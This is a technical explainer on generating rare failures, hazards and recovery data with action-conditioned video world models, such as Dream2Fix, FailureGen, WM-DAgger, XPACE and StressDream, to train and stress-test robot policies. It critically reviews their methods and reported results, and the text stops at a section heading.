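# Generating rare and hazardous situations in world models to train robust robots and embodied agents

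## Why robots rarely see danger in their training data, and what a world model adds

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its actions. Robotics researchers use world models to generate situations that recordings of real work seldom contain, such as a dropped cup, a missed grasp, a spill or a hand in the robot's path. They then test or train robots on the generated video, so nobody has to stand near a robot while it fails. The approach suits any robot that learns from camera images, including humanoids, legged robots and drones, though most of the research so far concerns robot arms that handle objects on a table. Much of the research began in driving. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) described the scarcity of safety-critical events as a serious obstacle, and *World Engine* (2026) now retrains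 driving policies on generated variants of dangerous moments from real logs.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Such a robot is controlled by a policy, a program that turns observations and instructions into actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's own joint readings at time t, and Aₜ is a short sequence of upcoming actions, called an "action chunk". A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy made by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text, and training it further on robot data to output actions. A rollout is one run of a policy, whether on a real robot, in a physics simulator or inside a world model.

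VLAs get most of their skill from imitation learning. A person performs a task, typically by controlling the robot remotely, and the policy learns to reproduce the person's action for each recorded observation. Kadam and Parsa report that π0, an influential VLA, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and the later LingBot-VLA on about 20,000.

### Why the recordings contain so little danger

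Dangerous situations are scarce in robot training data partly because developers filter out failed runs. *DROID* (2024), a widely used dataset, holds 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes. For the VLA in *MolmoAct2* (2026), the developers filtered DROID down to 74,604 episodes, all marked successful and free of long pauses. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), dataset builders frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or give them only a coarse label. Some recent VLAs do learn from failed episodes, using tags that rate how good each episode or action was.

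A failure is a run, or an event within one, in which the robot does not achieve an intended step. Robots fail often. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) reports a benchmark of seven policies on twelve real-robot tasks, in which 2,288 of the 3,118 policy rollouts (73.4%) failed, while all 600 human demonstrations were labeled "successful". People can also cause failures on purpose. The dataset in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) contains 4,545 failed trajectories on a two-armed robot, nearly all produced by human operators at the controls. Anyone who can pay for operators' time can therefore collect common failures. Rarer failures are harder to collect because a particular slip may depend on one combination of motion, object position and contact. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) notes that these can stay underrepresented even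 after many repeated runs.

Safety also limits which accidents researchers can stage. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes deliberate collection of failures as costly and hazardous to hardware. Staging a hazard can be worse, since a hazard is something in a situation that can harm people, property or the robot, whether or not the task succeeds. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists examples: a sharp object that could break a computer screen, a piece of plastic that should not go on a stove, and broken glass left on the floor. Setting up such scenes for a policy of unknown quality can endanger the robot, its surroundings and the people in the room. A laboratory can drop a plastic cup a hundred times, but it cannot safely run a hundred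 trials in which a knife passes close to someone's hand.

Other events are rare in themselves, and would be rare in the data even if every recording were kept. If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials. At two minutes a trial, that is 1,000 robot hours, nearly three times the 350 hours that 50 people took twelve months to collect for DROID.

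Those 1,000 hours yield three examples on average, too few to learn much from. Collecting a hundred would take about a million trials, or 33,000 hours, more than three times the robot data used to train π0. Yet a thousand deployed robots working nonstop at the same pace would encounter the event about three times an hour.

### Compounding error

Gaps in the data matter more because a policy's own small mistakes lead it into them. Suppose the gripper arrives a centimetre too far left and tilts the cup. No demonstration contains a tilted cup with the gripper in that position, so the policy's next action is a poor guess and pushes the cup further over. Roboticists call this compounding error, because each mistake leads to a state even less like the demonstrations.

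*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how errors compound when a policy learns from demonstrations. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step while in states like those in the demonstrations, the probability that it makes a first error during a task of T steps is at most about Tε. After that error, it may be in unfamiliar states and err at every remaining step, of which there are up to T, so the expected number of errors can reach T²ε. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and T at 100, a policy that always stayed in familiar states would make 0.1 errors per run on average, while the bound is 10. This is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

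Their remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, runs the policy, has the expert label each state it reached with the right action, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps from wherever the policy strays, the accumulated error grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where a crash does no damage, but a physical robot has to reach the bad states before anyone can label them.

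Continuous movement makes the problem worse than this count of errors suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can accumulate error exponentially in the length of the task, even in systems that damp out small disturbances by themselves. In the paper's simulations, policies drifted less when they executed several actions at a time, which is now standard in VLAs for manipulation, or generated actions by diffusion, a method explained below. Plain imitation can also keep the error small if the expert corrects deviations and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the intended path. Recovery data, meaning examples that start off the intended path and show how to return to it, is one source of that spread.

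### How a video world model produces a future

A policy takes in observations and puts out actions. A world model takes in observations and actions and puts out what happens next, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, draw the boundary there: a network that only recognises objects, chooses actions or scores success does not qualify. The type that matters most for generating accidents is the action-conditioned video world model, which generates video of the future from past camera images and a planned sequence of robot actions. Most current ones rely on diffusion or on a close relative, flow matching. From the descriptions by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, and by Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, the process runs roughly like this:

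1. An autoencoder, a network for compression, turns recorded robot video into a much smaller array of numbers, which keeps the computing cost down.
2. In training, the developers mix each array with random noise according to the formula α × video + σ × noise. From one noise level to the next, α shrinks and σ grows, until almost nothing of the video remains. A second network receives the noisy array along with earlier camera images and the robot's actions, and learns to estimate the noise.
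3. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise. Given the current camera images and a planned action sequence, it estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats, in some models about fifty times.
4. The autoencoder expands the clean array back into frames.

The Gemini Robotics Team built their simulator from Veo 2, a text-to-video model. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it accepts a starting image and a sequence of future robot poses, and they tiled the robot's four camera views into one picture to keep the views consistent with one another. A policy runs inside such a model by receiving the generated frames as if they came from real cameras and sending its next actions back to the model.

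In the standard deterministic form of step 3, the initial noise is the only source of randomness, so the same images, actions and noise always produce the same video. Changing only the noise produces a different video, which lets a single model represent several possible results of one action.

### Three kinds of rare situation

Engineers use "corner case" for situations that have little in common apart from being rare. One can alter three inputs to a diffusion world model (the actions, the starting images and the noise), and each suits a different kind of corner case.

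The first kind is the robot's own failure in an ordinary, or nominal, scene. For example, the gripper closes too late even though the table, the cup and the instruction all resemble the training data. Researchers generate such cases by altering the robot's actions. Li and colleagues take successful demonstrations and disturb the motion around when the gripper opens or closes, for instance by delaying the closure or shifting the hand sideways. Santhosh and colleagues instead cut the motion out of a recorded failure and insert it into a recording of a different scene.

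A hazardous scene is dangerous before the robot has done anything, for example because a knife lies beside the requested object or a person is reaching across the table. The robot may complete its task and still brush the blade against a hand, so failure and hazard need separate names. Altering the robot's actions does not help much if no recording contains the knife, so the Gemini Robotics Team edit the starting image. They use an image-editing model to add new objects to the overhead camera view, generate matching views for the other cameras, and then let the policy act. The edited scene is often out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike the data used to train the policy or the world model.

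An action that usually works can also occasionally end badly, even when neither the scene nor the action is unusual. Seo and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops an open bag from high above a table: sometimes the contents spill and sometimes they stay in. By the arithmetic above, if the model gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000, finding it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 randomly sampled videos, and each video takes a lot of compute. Steering instead changes how the generator samples so that a chosen kind of event appears, in this case by adjusting the initial noise until the video shows a spill. It can produce only events that the model's learned distribution already contains. Model plausibility is how likely an event is under that distribution, while physical fidelity is how closely the event matches what the same actions would cause in reality. An event can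 have one without the other.

Accidents can combine all of these, as when a normally secure grip slips while the robot is holding a full glass over a laptop. The distinction still helps when interpreting results, because practice in recovering from late grasps teaches a policy nothing about knives.

### What a world model offers, and what it lacks

Staged accidents have perfect physics but also the drawbacks already described. The older alternative is a hand-built physics simulator, which computes motion from equations and is just as safe as a world model. It can also repeat a failure at an exact offset and give the true position of every object, so it is a serious alternative to a world model as a source of failures. Its main weakness is that each scene takes a lot of work to build. Someone has to model the laptop, the sharp object and the kitchen, then tune lighting and materials until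 the images look real, which the Gemini Robotics Team say can take months. People, cloth and other soft objects are also hard to simulate accurately.

A video world model starts from a photograph of the workplace, so nobody has to build a replica of it. Earlier training on web video has also taught the model something about liquids, fabric and human bodies. But it learned physics from examples, so its videos can violate physical laws. Mei and colleagues describe objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

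The main difficulty is that a world model trained mostly on successful robot motion has to depict events it has hardly seen. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that a fixed training corpus may contain no examples of the rarest faults. Web video includes many spills and falls but no record of a robot's actions, so it shows what a falling cup looks like better than it shows which grasp will drop one.

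*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained world models on clips of simulated grasping, many of them off-target or mistimed. Each model received a clip's opening frame and the recorded robot motion, and the study compared the predicted path of each object with its true path. The baseline simply repeated the first frame. The best model's error for objects was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. One model, Cosmos3 Nano, predicted the gripper's position with 38% less error than the baseline but the object's with just 3% less. In the predictions, the arm moved but the objects tended to stay near where they had started, even when they tipped or slid in the original clips. Because the clips came from a physics simulator, unfamiliar imagery may explain some of the error.

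Adding more demonstrations of the same kind is unlikely to fix this. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that when a dataset shows one action per starting situation, a model can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. Such a model is prone to optimism bias, which means it tends to show success where the real action would fail. In an example from *WorldOracle*, by Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the real gripper closes without gripping the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

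## Making failures and recoveries by altering the robot's actions

The simplest way to generate a failure is to keep a real starting image, change the robot's actions and have the world model predict the result. For example, if a recording shows a gripper closing on a cup, a developer can delay the closing command by half a second and generate a new video from the same first image. The original recording shows which actions would have worked, but the new video is useful only if optimism bias does not cause the model to show the late grasp succeeding too.

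Researchers alter a robot's actions to generate videos of missed grasps and drops, which can train a program to detect and diagnose failures. They also generate recoveries, in which the robot returns to its path, and these can train the policy itself. The failure videos have to show correctly what happens to the object. Recoveries are easiest to generate when the robot has not touched anything.

### Disturbing a grasp that worked

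Dream2Fix, the system of Li and colleagues, uses Ctrl-World as its generator, a video world model that takes robot actions as its input instead of a written task description. The developers disturb each successful demonstration in a short window around the keyframe, the moment at which the gripper switches between open and closed. They produce four types of failure:

- The gripper closes late and may miss the object.
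- The gripper closes too weakly, so the object may drop.
- The gripper stays open when it should close.
- The gripper is off to one side, because random noise shifts its horizontal position during the approach.

Li and colleagues chose these types because current robotic world models can produce them stably. The list therefore reflects what the generator does well and is a poor guide to how often each mistake occurs on real robots. It omits errors in height or wrist rotation, collisions with neighbouring objects, and cases in which the robot moves correctly but the object slips by chance. Generating such chance slips calls for steering, as in StressDream.

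### Four filters and what gets past them

Each generated video has to pass four automatic checks:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, compares the video with the original success. It judges whether the new attempt failed and whether the picture is badly distorted.
2. An inverse dynamics model checks that the robot in the video moved as the actions required.
3. A network estimates the arm's seven joint angles in every frame. The video fails if a joint goes beyond its limits, or if it moves or accelerates faster than thresholds set on real demonstrations.
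4. A tracking program follows a grid of 100 points through the video. It scores how smoothly they move, whether they flicker in and out of view, whether neighbouring points stay together and whether the image as a whole moves continuously.

An inverse dynamics model works backwards from images to motion. Given two frames Iₜ and Iₜ₊d, which lie d steps apart, the network f estimates how far the gripper moved and turned between them. The check compares this estimate with the movement that the developers used to generate the video:

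e = ‖ f(Iₜ, Iₜ₊d) − (sₜ₊d − sₜ) ‖

Here s is the gripper's state, and e is the size of the mismatch. A video passes if e is at most a threshold τ, which Li and colleagues set using successful recordings. If the actions moved the gripper 3 cm to the left but the frames show it moving 1 cm, the mismatch in position is 2 cm.

Together the checks discarded 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000 pairs, each containing a failure and its correction. The generated failures had nearly twice the inverse-dynamics error of real demonstrations (0.015 against 0.008 for position). Some of the extra error may come from the checker rather than the videos, because Li and colleagues trained it only on successful motion.

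None of the four checks compares what happened to the object with a reference environment. Three concern the arm or the steadiness of the picture, and the vision-language model judges only whether the result looks like a failure. This is a serious gap because Zhao and colleagues found that predicted objects tend to stay where they started. If a misplaced gripper would knock over a real cup, a prediction that leaves the cup standing could still pass every check, since the arm moved correctly, the picture is steady and the grasp failed. The checks could also accept an offset so small that a real gripper would have caught the cup, as long as the world model showed a miss.

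### From a failure to a correction

Dream2Fix needs no human annotation, because each label is derived from the disturbance. If the noise shifted the gripper two steps to the right and three steps forward, the label is two steps to the left and three back. For a gripper error, the label is the right command and when to give it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these pairs to take a video of an attempt and output the type of failure and the correction. A fixed program then converts the correction into robot movements.

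Such a label describes how the attempt should have gone, which may differ from what the robot should do next. For example, moving two steps to the left will not help if the cup is now lying on its side.

The main measure, correction accuracy, gives partial credit. For a misplaced gripper it averages four scores: one for the type of failure, one for the stage of the task, and one for the correction along each horizontal axis. The comparison is with the strongest general-purpose model on each test:

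| Test | Dream2Fix's model | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction accuracy on generated failures | 81.3% | 19.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Correction accuracy on real failures | 47.2% | 37.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Real robot recovers from failures in the real test set | 46% | 36% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Real robot recovers from failures of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA | 40% | 30% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

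The jump from 19.7% to 81.3% looks so large because Dream2Fix generated both the training data and the test set. Both contain the same four disturbances, rendered by the same world model and labelled in the same format. Dream2Fix's model had learned from over 120,000 such examples how large an offset looks on screen and how many steps it corresponds to, while the general-purpose models received only a prompt describing the output format. On 100 real attempts at ten tasks, where no model had that advantage, Dream2Fix's lead shrank to about ten points.

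The results of the robot trials are similar. The 46% figure is zero-shot, meaning the model had no training on real failures, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 36% without training on Dream2Fix's data. With 50 runs in each setting, the ten-point difference is at most five recoveries.

Comparing Qwen3-VL-8B before and after fine-tuning gives a fairer estimate of what the generated data added. Training on synthetic video alone raised its correction accuracy on real failures from 18.3% to 47.2%, but its accuracy at judging whether a real attempt had succeeded fell from 93% to 82%. A developer might therefore do better to use another model to detect failures and this one to propose corrections. In either role, the model assists the robot's policy without changing it.

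### Transplanting a recorded failure

FailureGen takes the motion from a recorded failure, called the donor, and applies it to a successful recording, called the host. Santhosh and colleagues tried the method on a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. Of their 80 recordings, 45 were clean and 35 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop during the handover. They fine-tuned the world model Cosmos3-Nano on 66 of the recordings, including failures, so its training data included this robot losing hold of this kind of object.

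In one donor recording, a reel falls outside the bin. A labelling program built on vision-language models marks when the drop begins and ends. The developers then look for a host recording at the same step of the task, with the arms and objects in a compatible arrangement. In the one they choose here, the robot carries a blue reel without dropping it. They express the donor's motion as changes from one frame to the next, so the arm can begin the faulty movement from its position in the host recording instead of jumping to the donor's position. They also smooth the joins.

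The world model receives the host's first image, the spliced motion and a task description that doesn't mention failure. It generates a 3.2-second video of the blue reel dropping onto the surrounding table. The fall differs in timing and path from the one in the donor recording.

Santhosh and colleagues paired each of 27 donors with two hosts and generated two videos per pairing, for a total of 108 candidates. They kept 75 clips that showed a failure. The robot failed as intended in 69 of these and in a different way in the other six, so the team labelled the clips by what the video showed. Labelling by outcome suits this method because the same motion can end differently in a new scene. Unlike Dream2Fix's labels, these don't include a correction for a robot to carry out.

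Many of the 33 rejected candidates were probably intact videos of the robot carrying on successfully, since the team removed only 9.8% of generated data as unsuitable across its industrial experiments.

FailureGen may have an advantage with slips because it conditions the world model on the measured position of the gripper's fingers, which can differ from the commanded position. When a reel slips out of a real gripper, the fingers may close further than they could while holding it, so the transplanted motion may already contain a sign of the slip. FailureGen places recorded failures in more scenes, but it does not generate kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

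### A better failure detector

The researchers used the 75 clips to train a failure detector, a network that takes 1.2 seconds of video and predicts whether a failure is under way in the last frame. This is a test of a detector and not of a policy. Earlier warnings could help a robot stop in time, but the experiment does not show any robot dropping fewer reels. The test recordings came from a separate session with 36 failures and 41 clean episodes:

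| Training data | Failures detected | Average precision | Clean episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real, equal numbers of failure and normal examples | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, five normal examples per failure example | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision measures how reliably a detector ranks real failures above normal moments across all alarm thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. A count of detected failures is not enough, because the untrained detector caught 25 failures but also raised an alarm in every clean episode. With the generated clips, the detector caught all 12 slips, all ten handover drops and 11 of 14 missed pickups, and raised no false alarms in clean episodes.

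The rows differ in more than the use of generated clips. The two detectors trained on real data alone used the same recordings and differed only in how the team sampled and weighted the examples and how long it trained. Yet they differ by seven detected failures, more than the five that separate the better of them from the detector trained with generated clips. The amount of training also varied for that last detector. After inspecting false alarms, Santhosh and colleagues corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings. They scored every detector on the same final set, but such corrections can favour whichever detector's alarms they inspected.

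A second test used three tasks from ViFailback, the dataset of failures that human operators caused on a two-armed robot. Santhosh and colleagues trained a small and a larger vision-language model to classify whole episodes as successes or failures. Adding generated examples raised accuracy in five of the six combinations of task and model. The largest gain was on putting a can in a drawer, where the small model's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 97.0%. On putting vials and test tubes into a rack, which requires more precise placement, the small model's accuracy stayed at 58.5% while the larger model's rose from 49.6% to 54.1%.

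### Leaving the path and returning

A policy needs recovery data to prevent the small errors that lead to failure, since detecting a failure does not prevent them. When the camera is on the robot's wrist, generating this data is partly a geometry problem. Moving the gripper also moves the camera, so an off-path image shows the same scene from a slightly different viewpoint.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *NeRF in the Palm of Your Hand*, used neural radiance fields, networks that learn a 3D scene from photographs and render it from new viewpoints, to generate images of what a robot would see after straying from a demonstration. They rendered the view from the gripper after a random displacement ε and paired it with the action ε⁻¹a, which undoes the displacement and then performs the expert's action a. The method raised success rates in grasping tests on a real robot by an average of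 22.5 percentage points. The rendering requires a static scene, so they used it only for the part of each demonstration before the gripper closes.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Meets DAgger*, replaced the 3D model with an image diffusion model, which also works while the gripper is pushing or holding something. In ten trials per method of a robot pushing an apple to a target, their policy succeeded ten times, their re-creation of the earlier method five times, and plain imitation three times.

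Zhang and colleagues also described a problem called overshooting. If a generated image shows the view from slightly beyond the expert's next position, the action that leads to that position points backwards, away from the goal. They reduced the problem by aiming each action at the expert's position three steps ahead.

Both methods generate single images. *WM-DAgger* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an action-conditioned world model to generate video of the whole return. The model is Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model, trained further on demonstrations and on five minutes of "play" per task, in which a person moves a handheld gripper around and handles the objects without a goal. An action consists of only a few numbers, which can easily have little effect on a large video network's output, so *WM-DAgger* converts each action into an image-sized map that encodes how the camera's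 position and each pixel's line of sight change.

Recovery data then come out of five steps:

1. The system picks a random moment in a demonstration and a random direction.
2. It plans k steps in that direction and k steps straight back, each as long as an average step in the demonstrations.
3. The world model generates the 2k frames that the wrist camera would record.
4. The system compares the last frame with the real frame from the chosen moment and discards poor matches.
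5. It throws away the outward half and trains the policy only on the return, since the outward half would teach the policy to leave the path.

Some random deviations lead to returns that move the gripper against the direction of the task, so Yu and colleagues restrict which deviations they use. If the outward direction makes an angle θ with the expert's next action, the return makes an angle of 180° − θ with it. They discard deviations with θ below 120°, so the gripper first moves backward, usually at a slant. Every return then lies within 60° of the expert's next movement, and at least half of each return step's length is progress in that direction (cos 60° = 0.5).

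Removing this rule cut success in pushing a soft bag from 96.7% to zero, as the robot moved erratically in all directions instead of heading for the bag. But only a quarter of all directions in three-dimensional space satisfy the rule, and it leaves no examples that start ahead of the path, so the policy gets no practice in backing up after going too far.

### When the way back is the wrong lesson

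Reversing the gripper's path returns the gripper to where it was, but not anything it has pushed. If the deviation knocks the bag 5 cm aside, the expert's next move after the return will miss the bag. The reversed path is therefore a correct training example only if the deviation left the object undisturbed, or if the object moved out and back with the gripper, as a firmly held block would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit. Once a robot has tipped a cup in the wrong place and spilled the coffee beans, no return movement will put them back.

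The end-frame filter catches part of this problem. Once the camera returns to its old position, it should record the same view as in the demonstration. Yu and colleagues encode the last generated frame and the real frame with DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and discard every trajectory for which the similarity between the two encodings is below average. Errors in generated video build up over time, so they are most likely to be visible in the last frame. In one rejected example, a block had ended up in the wrong place.

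A clip in which the block has moved is unsuitable whether the world model made an error or correctly predicted a push. An error is harder to catch when the deviation would really have moved the block but the video shows it staying put. The clip then passes because its last frame matches the demonstration. World models tend to leave objects where they were, so these errors are likely to get through, especially when the gripper is close to the object.

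The threshold is also relative, so it discards roughly half of the clips even from an excellent batch and keeps roughly half of a poor one. The filter still helped. Without it, success in bag pushing dropped from 96.7% to either 66.7% or 46.7% (the paper gives both figures).

A policy trained on such returns therefore learns only to correct the robot's position before anything has gone wrong with the object. It does not learn skills such as picking up a dropped cup, because the reversed paths contain no examples of them.

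### Recovery data on real robots

Yu and colleagues tested four tasks on a real arm, using GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, as the policy. They compared plain imitation, imitation with images from the earlier diffusion method, and imitation with 1,500 generated returns per task. The table gives success rates, rounded to whole percentages. Each bag-pushing figure comes from 30 trials, and the pick-and-place figures come from 30 trials per object.

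| Task | Plain imitation | Method of Zhang and colleagues | Method of Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a soft bag, 1 demonstration | 7 | 13 | 73 |
| Pushing a soft bag, 3 demonstrations | 20 | 33 | 87 |
| Pushing a soft bag, 5 demonstrations | 27 | 40 | 93 |
| Pushing a soft bag, 10 demonstrations | 30 | 53 | 93 |
| Pushing a soft bag, 20 demonstrations | 30 | 57 | 97 |
| Pick-and-place, three familiar objects | 7–13 | 27–37 | 80–90 |
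| Pick-and-place, two new objects | 0–10 | 7–17 | 63–77 |
| Inserting a ballot paper into a slot | 13 | 27 | 73 |
| Folding a towel | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Plain imitation hardly improved after the fifth demonstration of bag pushing, as expected if errors compound. With 20 demonstrations, success rose from 46.7% with 300 generated returns to 63.3% with 900 and 96.7% with 1,500, but did not rise further with 3,000. Leaving the play recordings out of the world model's training lowered success to 83.3%. The main result, 93.3% success from five demonstrations, therefore also depends on the play recordings and a large volume of synthetic video.

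The lead over the older diffusion method may be somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues report that their image model works well only on images from ordinary lenses, and they cropped and straightened fisheye images before using it. Yu and colleagues recorded with a fisheye lens, so some of the distortion they found in the older method's images may come from the lens mismatch. This problem does not affect the comparison with plain imitation, where the gains are large on every task.

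Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XPACE*, applied the idea to a humanoid, XPENG's IRON robot. Their world model and policy share one video network, and they trained the world model on both failed and successful runs to counter optimism bias. To make recovery data, they selected the arm that moved most in a demonstration, shifted its hand away for 8 or 16 frames, and brought it back over the same number. They accepted deviations between 90° and 150° from the expert's next motion, a range that includes purely sideways drift, which the 120° rule would exclude.

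Each training example begins at the farthest point of the deviation, follows the generated return and then switches to the real recording of the expert finishing the task. The world model therefore has to be accurate for at most 32 frames, and its errors cannot spread into the rest of the example. The switch makes it even more important that the deviation not disturb any objects, since a cup that moved would jump back to its original position when the recording begins.

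The end-frame filter in *XPACE* is accordingly stricter. It uses three similarity measures, one based on a pretrained image network and two on pixels, with extra weight on nearby areas where the hands and objects are. On each measure, the end of the return must resemble the original frame more closely than the farthest point of the deviation did. It must also reach a fixed minimum, so every clip in a poor batch can be rejected. *XPACE* then ranks the clips that pass and keeps the best.

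These clips made up only 8% of the data in a final round of policy training. The team kept the earlier mixture for the other 92% so that the robot would not lose its ordinary skills. They ran 20 trials per task before and after this round. Success rose from 80% to 90% in putting a banana in a basket, from 55% to 75% in handing a cola to a person, and from 50% to 95% in pouring water. The average rose from 61.7% to 86.7%.

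The "before" figures for the banana and the water come from trials the team had already run for its main experiment. A more important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the policy also received extra training along with the recovery data. The pouring result makes this hard to dismiss, because pouring depends on turning the wrist and the synthetic deviations change only the hand's position, not its rotation. The recovery clips may have helped the robot reach and grip the bottle more reliably, or the extra training may have helped by itself. Giving a second copy of the policy the same amount of extra training without the 8% of recovery data would separate the two explanations.

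## Steering a video model towards a named bad outcome

Changing a robot's actions doesn't reveal every risk, because the original actions can already lead to a bad outcome. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans ten times with identical arm movements, the beans may stay in the bag nine times and spill once. To assess the risk of that drop, a developer has to keep the actions fixed and examine the different futures that could follow.

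The obvious way to find a spill is to generate several videos from different random noise and check each one. Suppose the world model gives a spill a probability of 1%. Ten videos then have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including one, so a developer who stops there will usually see none. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 videos. Seo and colleagues report that the larger of their two video models takes one to two minutes per clip on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, so 299 clips would take five to ten hours for a single sequence of actions.

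Their system, StressDream, searches for noise that produces the spill, which the developer describes in words.

### How the search works

With deterministic sampling, a video depends only on the starting images o, the actions a and the initial noise ε, so one can write it as f(ε, o, a). Let S measure how clearly a video shows the bad outcome. The overall aim is then a min-max objective:

min over a of [ max over ε of S( f(ε, o, a) ) ], with ε typical of random noise

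The inner maximum finds the worst future that the model supports for a given sequence of actions. The outer minimum picks the actions whose worst future is least bad. StressDream solves the inner problem. For the outer one, Seo and colleagues compare existing action sequences, such as recorded demonstrations, rather than searching for new ones.

The score S comes from a vision-language model, which receives the generated video and a question such as "Is the coffee bean spilled?":

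S = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 2% and "no" 98%, S is −3.9. At 90% and 10%, it is 2.2. These probabilities shift a little with every small change to the video, so they can show which changes help. A plain yes-or-no answer could not guide the search this way, because it would stay at "no" until the spill appeared. Since the vision-language model is a neural network, a program can also calculate the gradient of S, which is the direction in which to change the video to raise S fastest. That requires access to the network's weights, so Seo and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for the robot arm. It needed all three camera views as input at once, because it recognised failures much less reliably from a single view.

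One run goes as follows:

1. StressDream draws random noise and generates a video.
2. The vision-language model scores the video.
3. The program calculates how to change the noise to raise the score, and adds a correction that keeps the noise typical.
4. It applies a small change and generates the video again.

For the robot arm it repeats this ten times and returns the video with the highest score.

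### Keeping the noise typical

An unrestricted search soon reaches noise that no random draw would produce. The video model learned to clean up ordinary noise, so its output from this unusual noise is unreliable. In one of the paper's illustrations, people blur or turn into vehicles.

Requiring noise with a high probability density fails badly in high dimensions. *Ctrl-World*, the model that Seo and colleagues steered for the robot arm, compresses each camera view to a 24 × 40 grid with four numbers per cell. Three views and five frames make 57,600 numbers, and each number in the initial noise is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these numbers average about 1, so the length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of the squares) is close to √57,600 = 240. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, and more than 99.99%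 of draws have a length between 237 and 243.

The zero vector has the highest density, around 10^12,500 times that of a typical draw. But each number in a draw has only an 8% chance of falling within 0.1 of zero, and the chance that all 57,600 do is about 1 in 10^63,000. Nearly all draws land in a thin shell at a distance of 240 from zero, because the shell has far more volume than the region near zero. Statisticians call this shell the typical set.

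Length alone does not identify typical noise, so StressDream uses three penalties:

- **Length.** The penalty is (‖ε‖ − 240)², which rules out the zero vector. It is no obstacle to a vector made up of 57,600 ones, whose length is exactly 240.
- **Isotropy.** The program shuffles the numbers, cuts them into blocks of 240 and averages the products of every pair of positions across the blocks. In real noise, a position multiplied by itself averages about 1 and two different positions average about 0. The penalty grows with the squared deviations from this pattern. It catches the vector of ones, for which every product is 1.
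- **Spectral whiteness.** Someone could take real noise and sort it from the smallest number to the largest. Its length would not change, and after shuffling it would pass the isotropy test too, yet as an image it would be a smooth gradient. The third penalty therefore splits the noise into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine grain, and grows when some bands contain more energy than others.

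As a backstop, the program rescales the noise to length 240 whenever it strays by more than 3.

These checks apply to the noise and do not measure how likely the outcome is. Vectors in the shell all have nearly the same density, whether they lead to an outcome the model generates one time in ten or one time in a billion. StressDream can therefore show that a spill is possible under the model, but not whether it is common enough to worry about. This matters for robots because almost any action could conceivably end badly.

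### A shortcut past fifty denoising steps

The vision-language model's gradient gives the best change to the video, but the search needs the best change to the noise, which is fifty denoising steps earlier. Calculating that change exactly requires backpropagating through every step, which takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can shrink to almost zero along the way.

StressDream replaces the calculation with an approximation:

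gradient with respect to the noise ≈ β × gradient with respect to the video

Here β is a constant. If raising a number in the compressed video would raise the score, the program raises the number at the same position in the noise. Earlier research on image generation supports this, since it found that a denoiser's output at each position depends mainly on its input at that position.

Seo and colleagues compared the approximate and exact gradients on Ctrl-World, which is small enough for the exact calculation to fit on one chip. Only the approximate gradient raised the vision-language model's score. They suspect that rounding errors and fading signals spoiled the exact gradient. The comparison is good evidence that the approximation works in practice, but not that it is close to the true gradient, because the computed "exact" values may have been wrong.

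With the shortcut, each search step requires one video generation and two passes through the vision-language model, which is only slightly more computation than generating and scoring a random sample. On the larger video model, a 20-step search takes about 30 minutes.

### A toy car with known dynamics

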